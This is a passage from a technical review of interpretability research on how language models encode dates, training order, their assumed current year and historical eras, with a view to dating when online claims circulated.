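But the researchers chose headlines about events that a reader could place in time. They kept only stories from the first ten pages of the print edition and from the foreign, national, politics, Washington and obituary desks, and dropped headlines with a question mark. One remaining headline was "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj". The pilgrimage and the newspaper's report both date from 2020, so a probe that outputs 2020 could be decoding either date. The State of the Union speeches mentioned earlier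 have the same problem.

Separating event dates from circulation dates would require headlines for which the two differ by years. In November 2013, for example, many newspapers marked fifty years since the assassination of John F. Kennedy. For such a headline, a probe for event dates should output 1963 and a probe for circulation dates should output 2013. This test still wouldn't show whether models represent the community where a claim circulated, because every headline on the list came from a single newspaper. Nor would it show how they represent a claim that people repeat for years, since each headline has only one publication date.

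### How much the words explain

The wording of a headline may be enough to date it. The phrase "socially distanced", for example, points to 2020 or soon after. Gurnee and Tegmark did not compare their headline probes with a classifier that uses only the headline's words.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for the historical figures, using static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The average of these lists over the words in a person's name predicted the year of death without a language model, with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57 depending on the embeddings. Llama-2 7B reached 0.78 in the same analysis.

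A second baseline used embeddings of Wikipedia articles instead of words, so two people with the same name had different embeddings. On the figures with an article embedding, it scored 0.80 and Llama-2 scored 0.82, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, because its input already identifies the person, while the language model has to infer this from the name. Still, the result suggests that much of what the model adds is identifying the person, after which fairly simple associations are enough to give an approximate date.

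The dates are very approximate. The list covers almost 2,800 years, so someone who knew only each person's century could score an R² of nearly 1. Barenholtz found that Llama-2 7B's median error was 95 years, compared with 175 for one of the word embeddings. Within a century, the model's predictions were only weakly related to the correct order (a correlation of 0.12). Holding out a fifth of the people at a time, as one continuous block of death years, reduced the R² to 0.19. So although leaving out one year of headlines made predictions only slightly worse, leaving out a longer period may make them much worse.

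These results show that a good R² can come from associations between words. They don't settle what the headline probes detect, because Barenholtz did not test headlines, and knowing the century doesn't help date headlines from a single decade.

In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar lack of precision in newer models. Their probes put events in nearly the right order over long spans, but within five-year windows the rank correlation between predicted and true dates was below 0.3 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Such a probe could distinguish QAnon from a 1990s rumour but would be unreliable at distinguishing a claim circulating in 2017 from one circulating in 2019.

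In the same study, models also answered questions about dates while playing historical characters, such as Marilyn Monroe. For questions about when US presidents held office, this raised the error of the probes on Llama 3.1 8B from 2.6 to 10.8 years, though the probes still put the dates in almost the right order. Playing a character also lowered the model's accuracy at confirming or denying the release years of artworks from 85 to 39 percent. Bai and colleagues attribute this drop to a shift in the model's representation of time, but the probe's error for artworks rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years, too little to explain it. More likely, the dates remained decodable but the model made less use of them when in character.

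### Changing the date inside the model

To test whether Llama-2 uses the dates that their probes decoded, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probes. The activation of one of these "time neurons", in layer 19 of the 7B model, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. As described earlier, holding that activation at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous work.

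They also set time neurons to zero and checked which Wikipedia passages became harder to predict. For one neuron, nine of the ten most affected passages were about pop music, mostly from the early 1990s, such as a sentence about a single "released in June 1993". The model evidently uses this neuron to predict text, but perhaps little more than text about music from a certain period. The tested passages all came from articles about places and recent art and entertainment, so the test could not show any effect on news.

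Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people and saved the activations at the end of each name. They then used partial least squares to find the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the model's answers. Seven directions were enough to predict the year the model gave, whether or not it was correct, with an R² of 0.91.

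To test whether these directions affect the answer, they added a vector to the activations:

new activation = old activation + α × u

Here u is one of the directions and α sets how far to move along it. The researchers did this in five neighbouring layers, at the name and the tokens next to it. When asked when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, the unaltered model correctly answered 1902. Moving further and further along one direction changed the answer to 1929, then 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012, while moving the other way gave 1882 and 1880. The answers often jumped by decades or stayed the same over several steps, so the method doesn't control the year precisely. But across 100 people not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the size of the change and the year given was 0.84.

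Moving along the birth-year directions also changed the answers to questions about when people died, with a correlation of 0.68. Part of this is reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui also found side effects between less related properties, and suggest that some directions represent larger or smaller numbers in general. Van Adrichem and colleagues located where models store a year given in the prompt, and found that the same part of the activations also responded to four-digit numbers that weren't dates.

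So the model uses something like a birth year when answering a question about one. But birth years often appear explicitly in encyclopedias, and models may not treat the unstated date of a rumour in the same way. A direction that a probe reads accurately may also have no effect on a model's output.

### Attention heads that carry the year

Facts that change over time give a different test, because the right answer depends on the year in the question. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the parts of a model that connect the year to the answer. They concentrated on attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For a model to complete "In 2009, the president of South Korea was", some head has to combine the year with the country.

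They gave three models facts of this kind, such as who led a country or which team an athlete played for. For each connection inside the model, they estimated how much removing it would lower the log-probability of the right answer, and kept the connections with a large effect. They did the same for facts that don't change, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit. Some heads were important only for the changing facts, and the researchers called these "temporal heads". They then switched off these heads, two in Llama-2 7B and one in each of the other models:

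| Model | Facts that change | Facts that don't change | General knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The first two columns give the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, and the last column gives an accuracy score out of 100. Switching off the heads mostly affected the facts that change, but the effect was modest, so other parts of the model must also carry information about the year.

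The large drop for Phi-3-mini is also misleading, because it comes almost entirely from questions about countries' defence budgets, where the score fell from 73.7 to 11.5. The average over the other six kinds of fact fell by only 0.7 points. In Llama-2, the score fell most for the highest-grossing film of a given year, from 23.1 to 9.4, while the score for presidents fell only from 80.7 to 75.6.

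Two further results suggest that the heads carry more than a number. They still had some effect when the question described the year instead of stating it, as in "the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". Park and colleagues also copied a head's output from prompts the model had answered correctly for 2009 and added it to a prompt the model had got wrong. The model's answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, which was correct. When they tried every head in Llama-2, one of the two temporal heads was the most successful at such corrections.

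Not every model seems to have these heads. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, repeated the search on three newer models. They found temporal heads in Gemma 2 2B but none in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B.

### Splitting a layer into features

Besides attention heads, each layer of these models has a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Govindan and colleagues therefore used transcoders, networks that learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input with many more units, of which only a few are active at a time:

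f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the MLP's input and ŷ is the transcoder's copy of the MLP's output. The function σ sets most units to zero. Each number in f is a "feature", which ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing in the text, such as a year that begins with 20.

To find the features that mattered, they asked the models questions such as "In 2024, who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?" and estimated how strongly each feature influenced the others and the answer. If a table A holds the direct influences, A² holds those that pass through one intermediate feature, A³ those that pass through two, and so on. The total is

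B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They kept the influential features that were active on the words giving the year, and compared them across questions about 2020 to 2024. In Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the study, they distinguished three kinds:

- "Common temporal" features were active for every year. There were 31, mostly in layers 4 to 7, and they responded to things like four-digit years.
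- "Common to the year" features were active for one particular year, with about 40 for each.
- "Chrono-semantic" features, a subset of the second kind, also responded to what was happening at the time. Automatically generated descriptions of them include "coronavirus pandemic" and "names of politicians and celebrities".

Reversing the activations of the 31 common temporal features lowered the quality of the model's answers to questions about 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing 31 other features lowered it only to 0.74. With the temporal features reversed, the model also became more likely to answer as if asked "Who recently won …?" than to give the answer for the stated year.

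But the intervention did more than remove the effect of the year. The model's answers were worse than when the question had no year, and it gave more probability to answers that were right for neither the dated nor the undated question. This may be partly because the intervention pushed features to negative values that they wouldn't normally take. Ablating only the five most important features did less damage, leaving a score of 0.56, and made the right answers to the dated and undated questions about equally likely.

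The evidence is also much weaker for the other two models. In Qwen3-4B, ablating the control features did nearly as much damage as ablating the temporal ones, and ablating the temporal features also made the model worse at school mathematics problems. In Llama 3.2 1B, ablating the control features ruined almost every answer, so the control cannot be used to tell whether the temporal features are special.

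Steering towards a particular year mostly failed. Govindan and colleagues asked the undated question and amplified the features for the year they wanted. For 2020, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.18, about half of the 0.35 that the model reached when the question stated the year. For 2024 it rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. They suggest several reasons: they amplified the features at nearly every token, they left the word "recently" in the question, and they didn't change the attention heads that determine how the model uses the year. (Steering a model towards the outlook of a whole era is a different problem.)

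The chrono-semantic features are the most interesting for dating claims, because they might be active when a text contains no date. To test this, the researchers had another language model list people, places and events typical of each year from 2015 to 2024. In Gemma, individual features responded most strongly to items from one or two neighbouring years, and not at all to text unconnected with any period. Qwen showed roughly the reverse, with features most active on such text, and Llama showed no clear pattern.

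Gemma's features could thus help date a claim that mentions the people or events of its time. But a feature that responds to a topic will do so regardless of when the text was written. The coronavirus feature would presumably be active both for a March 2020 post blaming the pandemic on a laboratory leak and for a history of the pandemic written years later.

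## How models encode the order of training and the current year

Language models contain traces of the order in which they learned things, and they write as though the present were a particular year. A probe trained to decode a claim's circulation date from a model's activations might pick up either of these signals instead.

### Traces of training order

To look for traces of training order, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data in a known order. They started with four questions and answers about each of 16,000 famous people, such as when the person was born and what they did, and replaced every name with either a random string or a phrase such as "prickly cyan mouse". (The random strings and test questions came from an earlier study, also by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, of whether models learn to trust reliable sources.) They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned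 Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on one group after another, with five passes over each. Then they asked the model about the names in a form that the fine-tuning data did not contain, such as "What does prickly cyan mouse mean?"

For each group, they averaged the activations at the last token of the question, in layer 13 of 16. If c₁ to c₆ are the six averages, the direction from the first group to the last is

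d = the average of (c₆ − c₁) over several runs and test questions

and the position of group k along it is

position = cₖ · d / ‖d‖

The six groups fell along this direction in the exact order of training, with wider gaps between the more recent ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the experiment four times with different names, but computed the direction from only two of the runs. The groups in the other two also fell in the right order, so the direction isn't specific to one set of names. They suspect the direction already existed in the model before fine-tuning, since otherwise each run would probably have created a different one.

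Averages can line up even when the individual names overlap a lot, so the researchers also trained probes on single names. After training on 80 percent of the names from the first and last groups, a probe classified the remaining names correctly over 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes did worse on neighbouring groups, especially early ones. When they mixed all six groups together from the start of fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 50 percent, so the earlier probes weren't relying on the names themselves.

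In a version of the experiment with two groups, the researchers also trained the model to say which stage a name came from, and it was right for 79.8 percent of the names left out of this extra training. Later parts of the network can therefore use the signal, although nobody has shown that a model does so without being taught to.

### What the direction measures

The direction seems to encode how recently the model last saw a name, though it might also partly measure how familiar the name is. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one of the earlier groups again, as a seventh stage, that group moved to the "most recent" end, which rules out the possibility that the direction encodes only when the model first saw a name. But giving one group fifteen training passes instead of five also moved it towards the recent end, and groups that the model had never seen were at the opposite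 end from the most recent one.

Another result fits neither interpretation well. The researchers trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together, so that it had seen every group equally recently. The probes' accuracy at separating the first group from the last fell to about 63 percent, but most of the drop came in the first few passes, and the averages stayed in their original order. Perhaps training doesn't remove a distinction that doesn't hurt the model's predictions.

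The model might also be more confident about names it learned recently, and the probes might be detecting that confidence. To check, Krasheninnikov and colleagues selected names so that the early and late groups matched on six statistics of the activations, such as their overall size. They did the same for seven statistics of the model's output, such as how evenly it spread its probability over possible next tokens. Each kind of matching lowered the probes' accuracy more than discarding names at random did, but only at two of the last ten token positions. Matching on the text that the model went on to generate, or on how well it had predicted the preceding tokens, didn't remove the signal either. So confidence and prediction error explain at most some of the effect, and the researchers say they don't know what explains the rest.

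The most relevant of their experiments for claims had a much weaker result. They put every name in both training stages but asked different questions about it in each, then tested whether a probe could tell which stage had contained a particular question. Accuracy was only about 60 percent, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. Most claims, such as those about Hillary Clinton, are about people and places that appear throughout a model's training data, so they resemble this experiment more than the one with invented names. A newly coined word like "QAnon" is closer to an invented name.

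### Training order and the calendar

Training order could reveal a claim's date only if the model were trained on older text first. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, as *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the invented example of 1,000 documents about QAnon, 35 were from 2017 and 50 from 2023. In a random order, the documents from each year would on average come halfway through training. The last document from 2017 would on average come 97 percent of the way through and the last from 2023 98 percent, a small difference that exists only because there are more documents from 2023.

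The output of a probe for training order could still be mistaken for a date. More training on a name moves it towards the recent end, so a heavily covered claim from 2017 might appear more recent than an obscure one from 2022. If the newer claims in a test set were also more common in the training data, the probe would put them in roughly the right order without any information about when they circulated.

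Some developers train models on text in date order. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, whose base models were trained on early text and then on later text, with a version saved for every year from 1999 to 2024. Fabre and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order, and compared it with a model of the same size trained on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024. They tested both on facts that change, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year. The versions saved during the sequential training did best on the year just before their data ended. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020, and was close to chance on 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the crawls cover different years, but the order of the data clearly affected which years the models did best on.

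Training order in such a model would only roughly follow the calendar, because each crawl also contains older pages. An item's position along the direction that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found also shifts when the model is trained on that item again. If the same happens in pretraining, QAnon's position would be near the last year in which people wrote about it a lot, rather than 2017, when it began.

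Training in date order may also make a model rely less on the dates in the text. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, generated records about invented people, such as "In 2010, John Ivy Bi … worked at Under Armour in San Jose, CA." Each person appeared 1,000 times between 2000 and 2024 and changed employer about ten times. Zhao and Zhu trained some models on the records in date order and others on the same records shuffled. They then calculated how much knowing the year could help a model predict a detail such as the employer:

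value of the year = (lowest possible loss without the year) − (lowest possible loss with the year)

In shuffled data, using the year can lower a model's average loss by the mutual information between the year and the detail, given the person. Suppose someone worked for one company in the first half of the period and another in the second. A model that ignores the year can do no better than give each company a probability of 50 percent, for a loss of 1 bit per prediction. A model that uses the year can avoid this loss. In date order, neighbouring records about the person nearly always name the same company, so repeating the latest one works almost as well as using the year. For stretches of Zhao and Zhu's data, using the year could lower the loss by 0.69 bits per record when the records were shuffled and by at most 0.01 bits when they were in date order.

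Models trained on text in date order gave good answers about the period covered by their most recent training data and poor answers about other years, even when the question stated the year. To trace how a model used the year, Zhao and Zhu copied single activations from a question about 2024 into the same question about an earlier year. In the model trained on shuffled data, the year affected activations at the position where the answer begins, starting in the first attention layer. In the date-ordered model, its influence built up slowly and remained weak.

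Shuffling therefore destroys the link between training order and the calendar, but it makes dates more useful for prediction. When statements from 2017 and 2022 are mixed together, any clue to a text's year helps a model predict what the text says. Zhao and Zhu's records state the year outright. Most forum posts don't, but subtler clues should help in the same way.

Training in stages complicates this a little, because the final stages may contain newer text than the first. The Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo 2 models first on general web text and then on a smaller, curated collection. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched samples from both stages for phrases such as "In 2021 there" and found the year at which the next verb switched from mostly past tense to mostly present or future. That year was 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. The text a model learns later could therefore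 be newer on average, even if each stage is shuffled.

### The year a model treats as the present

The same switch from past to present tense reveals the year that a model treats as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the words "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050 and defined the tense-based current year as

the first year for which P(was, were) < P(is, are, will)

In a test of 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained), the year each model treated as current was, on average, about 10 months away from the end of its training data. It was too early for eight models, too late for one and correct to the year for four. Effective cutoffs were off by 2.7 years on average, though the comparison isn't quite fair because they don't measure when the training data ends.

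The year implied by a model's choice of verb tense seems to come directly from patterns in the training text. In the two OLMo 2 models tested, this year moved forward by two years when the second stage of training began (from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model). The year at which the training text switches tense also moved forward, but by four years.

To find where the larger of these models, with 7 billion parameters, processes the year, the researchers searched for a single direction u in its activations that controls the tense. They took two prompts with different years and replaced one prompt's value along u with the other's:

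new activation = old activation + ((other activation − old activation) · u) × u

Here u has length 1, so only the value along u changes. If u encodes the year, giving a prompt about 1960 the value from a prompt about 2040 should make the model continue with "will" instead of "was". The researchers found directions that worked in layers 4 to 22 of 32, at the last token of the year. Random directions gave the expected tense in only 14 percent of pairs, those where both prompts called for the same tense anyway.

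This is good causal evidence, but it concerns the year in the prompt rather than the current year. The test only checks the tense, so the direction might encode only whether the prompt's year is in the past. The prompt doesn't state the current year, which shows up only as the point where the model switches from "was" to "is".

### Two current years in one model

Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked models directly for the current year with ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is". After pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011 and varied widely between prompts, although its verb tenses implied 2023. It consistently answered 2023 only after fine-tuning on example conversations. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those conversations and repeated the fine-tuning, the model answered 2223, while its verb tenses implied 2022.

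They then tried to change both years at once. The simplest method was to begin the prompt with "The current year is", followed by a year from 1900 to 2250. The success rates given earlier are for a version of the smaller model that they had fine-tuned with prompts of this kind. They were 94.6 percent for the stated year and 1.7 percent for the tense-based year. The 1.7 percent is six of the 351 years, and these six probably matched by chance, because the tense-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

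Editing the model's weights could move either year separately. One edit changed the stated year to each of eight targets exactly, while the tense-based year stayed between 2020 and 2023. Another moved the tense-based year to within six years of every target, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. This separation isn't surprising, because the edits were designed to be narrow. But switching off parts of the larger model also gave different results for the two tasks. The verb's tense consistently depended on the parts that process the year in the prompt, while the parts that mattered for the stated year varied with the wording of the question.

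The separation isn't equally sharp in every model. In Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the Qwen models tested, the prompt changed the stated year every time and the tense-based year in 53.3 percent of cases. That was the highest tense-based rate among the twelve models prompted this way, and larger models didn't always do better than smaller ones.

A model can therefore hold two largely unconnected representations of what seems to be one date. The same could be true of the date when a claim was circulating. The activations a model uses to answer when QAnon was circulating might be separate from those that influence how it continues a post from 2017, so changing one set might not affect the other.

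Van Adrichem and colleagues also replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Paris climate talks, there". The models they tested continued mostly in the past tense, even for events after their training data ended, such as the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. This may be because people usually write about a named event after it has happened. Claims tend to name people and events rather than years, so they may not activate the direction that responds to "In 2017". A researcher who looked for circulation dates only along that direction could miss any that the model might represent elsewhere.

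## How models represent a whole historical period

People who circulate a claim also share the vocabulary, factual knowledge and beliefs of their time. If a model associates these with one another, one clue to the period, such as an outdated word, should affect what it writes about unrelated subjects. Researchers can test this by changing the model, but not with a probe for single years.

### Old bird names

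In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 very short exchanges, with three passes over the data. The user's message was always "Name a bird species", and the answer was a bird name used in the 19th century but no longer in use. Afterwards, the model also answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the 19th century. It gave the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said the US had 38 states.

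The US had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, while the telegraph was a recent invention in the 1840s and 1850s, so the model's answers evidently did not reflect a single date. Betley and colleagues don't suggest that they did. Their 19th-century "persona" is a set of behaviours and characters that may share only the assumption that it is the 19th century.

They explain the result in Bayesian terms:

P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona)

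A modern assistant would almost never answer with archaic names only, so the answers are strong evidence for a 19th-century persona. If a modern assistant gave an archaic name in 1% of its answers and a 19th-century persona did so in 50% (both numbers are invented), 208 archaic answers would be 50²⁰⁸, or about 10³⁵³, times as likely under the 19th-century persona.

But a persona that speaks like someone from the 19th century only when asked about birds fits the data equally well, so the choice between the two depends on the prior, P(persona). Betley and colleagues suggest that the prior is higher for the broad persona because the model's pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers, real and fictional, but none who sound like one only when talking about birds. They also cite a study of models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, in which the narrow version of the behaviour required larger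 changes to the weights than the broad one. They did not run that test on the bird names, and they present their explanation as speculation after the fact.

The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4.1 links the vocabulary of a period to its facts and outlook. But the period was a whole century, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model makes such links for the year or two needed to place a claim like QAnon's. The model could also have learned what belongs to the 19th century from history books and historical novels rather than from texts written at the time.

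### Steering towards an era

Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, so it does not reveal how the model represents a period. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, changed the activations instead. They divided English into Old (450–1150), Middle (1150–1500), Early Modern (1500–1700) and Modern (1700 to the present), and Chinese into four eras starting in the 12th century BC. They then built a vector for each of the three older eras in each language:

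1. They instructed the model to act as someone from the era and gave it 15 tasks, such as describing a wedding or explaining how to treat a fever. It did the same tasks as a modern person. The difference between its average activations in the two cases is the role-play vector.
2. They computed a second vector from real texts of the era, about 60,000 tokens of prose and 30,000 of verse, and mixed the two: v = α × v(role-play) + (1 − α) × v(texts).
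3. In some versions of the method, they fitted a smooth curve through the eras, so that they could also steer towards a point between two of them.

To steer the model, they added the vector in proportion to the size of the activation:

new activation = old activation + λ × ‖old activation‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here the added vector is 5 to 15 percent as long as the activation (λ between 0.05 and 0.15). One model, steered towards Early Modern English and asked how to live a good life, generated "Thou shalt know thyselfe first, then seeke vertue".

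The vector might carry only spelling and grammar. To check, An and colleagues collected sentences with the same meaning in the language of each era, such as "Time waits for no one" and the Middle English "Tyme abideth noon, it passeth as a streem". They found the main directions in which the activations for such sentences differ, and subtracted the part of the era vector that lies along them. If the columns of U are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, what remains is

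v(rest) = v − UUᵀv

They measured success by the future leakage rate, the share of the people, inventions and other things named in an answer that date from after the target era. For example, if a model steered towards Old English lists Kant as a famous philosopher, that counts as a leak. The table gives the average rate over the three older eras for the simplest method and the most elaborate one:

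| Model | Role-play vector only | Mixed vector with curve |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B (base) | 0.338 | 0.260 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (instruction-tuned) | 0.370 | 0.356 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.187 | 0.420 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.260 | 0.449 |

An and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the elaborate method does better, but it does much worse for Llama and Gemma. The standard deviations range from 0.20 to 0.39, larger than nearly all of the differences between methods. A low leakage rate is also ambiguous, because an answer that names nothing datable can't count as leakage. By the paper's definitions, the leakage rate and the share of things that fit the era should add up to 1. For the base Qwen model with the role-play vector they add up to 0.70, apparently because many answers named nothing that could be dated.

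Subtracting the style directions had mixed effects. On a separate set of questions, the elaborate method slightly reduced the base Qwen model's leakage, from 0.193 to 0.169. Gemma's leakage rose with all four methods, in one case from 0.211 to 0.312. In the oldest era, leakage rose noticeably even for the base Qwen model. An and colleagues conclude that current models don't fully separate a text's period from its style.

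The choice of eras is the method's main weakness for dating claims. Old English is nearly a foreign language to a modern reader, so its vector partly represents a language rather than a period. When the researchers added this vector while the model was processing a request in Chinese, the model replied in Old English. The method also puts everything since 1700 into a single era, so it cannot distinguish a 1710 rumour from a 2017 one. The bird names largely avoid the problem with Old English, since they are a few hundred words rather than another form of English.

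### Models that have read only old text

A dated-corpus model is trained only on text written before a chosen date or within a chosen period, so ideally it has no later knowledge to suppress. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 percent of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries.

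To test the cutoff, they took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They gave the model a description of each event with its year and measured how improbable it found the text:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(description and year) / length in bytes

They also asked instruction-tuned versions of the models (fine-tuned to answer questions) about 1,744 of the events, and used another language model to check whether each answer added something correct to the description. The table compares TypewriterLM with three other dated-corpus models. Where a model has both a base and an instruction-tuned version, the bits per byte are for the base version.

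| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, before cutoff | Bits per byte, after cutoff | Events known, before cutoff | Events known, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

For TypewriterLM, the difference is 0.369 bits per byte. For a description of 60 bytes that adds up to 22 bits, which makes a typical later event over four million times less probable than a typical earlier one. Later events aren't harder to predict in general, since the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed fairly flat from decade to decade. (Llama's own score after its 2023 cutoff is 42 percent higher than before it, but this rests on only 38 events.)

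Part of the rise is probably due to new words rather than new events. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained Polish models on text from 1800 to 1918 and compared words from the period with later words in matched sentences. For the largest model, with 349 million parameters, surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. The effect of new words should also grow with time, which would fit a result in *Introducing talkie*. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) gave Talkie-1930, their 13-billion-parameter model, nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

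The low figures for knowledge of later events are weaker evidence than they seem, because TypewriterLM also showed knowledge of only a fifth of the events before its cutoff. It gave both the year and further correct details for only 6.2 percent. Since it recalls so few of the events its training data certainly covered, the data could also have covered many later events that it fails to recall.

### How later text leaks in

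One cause is that a catalogue may date a journal or other series by the year it began, so a filter for old text also lets in the later volumes. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about Czechoslovakia becoming a republic in 1918 to a probable source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

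Old books can also contain modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to remove documents with anachronisms from Talkie's 260 billion tokens, but the model still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They found that the newest software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts, and that fine-tuning introduces modern habits. They used Anthropic's Claude to judge Talkie's answers during fine-tuning, and an earlier version wrote in "listicles" afterward. Luo and colleagues tried to keep out modern habits by fine-tuning on answers made up almost entirely of words from historical source passages.

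Searching the text for later dates can produce false positives. Kocur's search flagged a 1908 loan that ran until 1968 and an encyclopedia in which the scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989. But the archive's date field flagged none of 13 scans from collections of modern editions. Kocur estimates that later text makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the final corpus.

Texts without publication dates are harder still. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. Liu first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines, which put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting model could continue a list of emperors' reigns past 1840. Liu rebuilt the corpus, but a further audit found at least four books that may date from after 1840, and none of the tests on the finished model revealed them.

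### Tracing a claim through yearly models

A single historical model can only help place a claim before or after its cutoff. A series of models with successive cutoffs could show when the claim entered the training text. Luo and colleagues describe one such family, Ranke-4B, whose 4-billion-parameter models have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, Ranke-4B's makers list dated training data, enforced cutoffs and systematic tests for anachronism among the requirements for such models.

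For internet claims, the more useful series are recent ones that economists built to keep later information out of financial forecasts. One is ChronoGPT, the yearly series by He, Lv and colleagues. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text and saved a version for every month from 2013 to 2024, including versions from just before and just after Q's first post.

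To trace a claim, a researcher could compare it with a control sentence that has nearly the same wording but that nobody circulated. For example, the claim might be "Q is a government insider" and the control "K is a government insider". For the model whose training text ends with year y, the claim's advantage in bits is

advantage(y) = log₂ P(claim) − log₂ P(control)

Anything that makes both sentences more probable, such as a better grasp of English, cancels out.

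The invented example of 1,000 documents about QAnon shows what the result might look like if we assume that the probability of each sentence is proportional to the number of training documents that contain it, plus 5. The 5 represents what the model would guess from general patterns. If N documents contain the claim and none contain the control, the advantage is log₂((N + 5)/5).

| Text up to the end of | Documents so far | Advantage (bits) | Gain over previous year |
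|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 0.0 | |
| 2017 | 35 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2018 | 200 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 2019 | 330 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| 2020 | 660 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 870 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| 2022 | 950 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 7.7 | 0.1 |

The largest gain is in 2017, when the claim first appeared, although almost ten times as many documents date from 2020. Recovering the number of documents requires reversing the formula. For example, an advantage of 3.0 bits gives 5 × (2³ − 1) = 35 documents. This works much better for the start of a claim than for its decline, because an error of 0.1 bits corresponds to about 3 documents in 2017 but about 70 in 2023, more than the 50 that were new that year. Training a separate model on each year's text alone would avoid the problem, but each model would have much less text to train on.

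Real probabilities won't match document counts this closely, but a controlled experiment by Liu suggests that the approach can work. Liu trained two small models on nearly the same Chinese text. The first model's corpus ended around 1840, and the second's had 2.7 percent more text, mainly court records from 1821 onwards. Liu then measured, decade by decade, how well each model predicted histories that were in neither corpus. For events from the 1360s to the 1810s, the two models' scores stayed within 2 percent of each other. For the 1820s, where the added records begin, the first model needed 7 percent more bits than the second, and from the 1840s on it needed 10 to 20 percent more.

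This result is informative because it compares the two models. A third model, trained on no text from after 1644, did 17 percent worse than the first on events after 1840, although neither was trained on text about those years. Familiarity with the style of official records evidently helps by itself. Liu also found that a model with a different training history produced a curve of similar shape, and warns that the shape of one curve can't date a model. A test using claims would similarly need to control for the style of the community where each claim circulated, since a model trained on more text from /pol/ will assign a higher probability to any sentence in that style.

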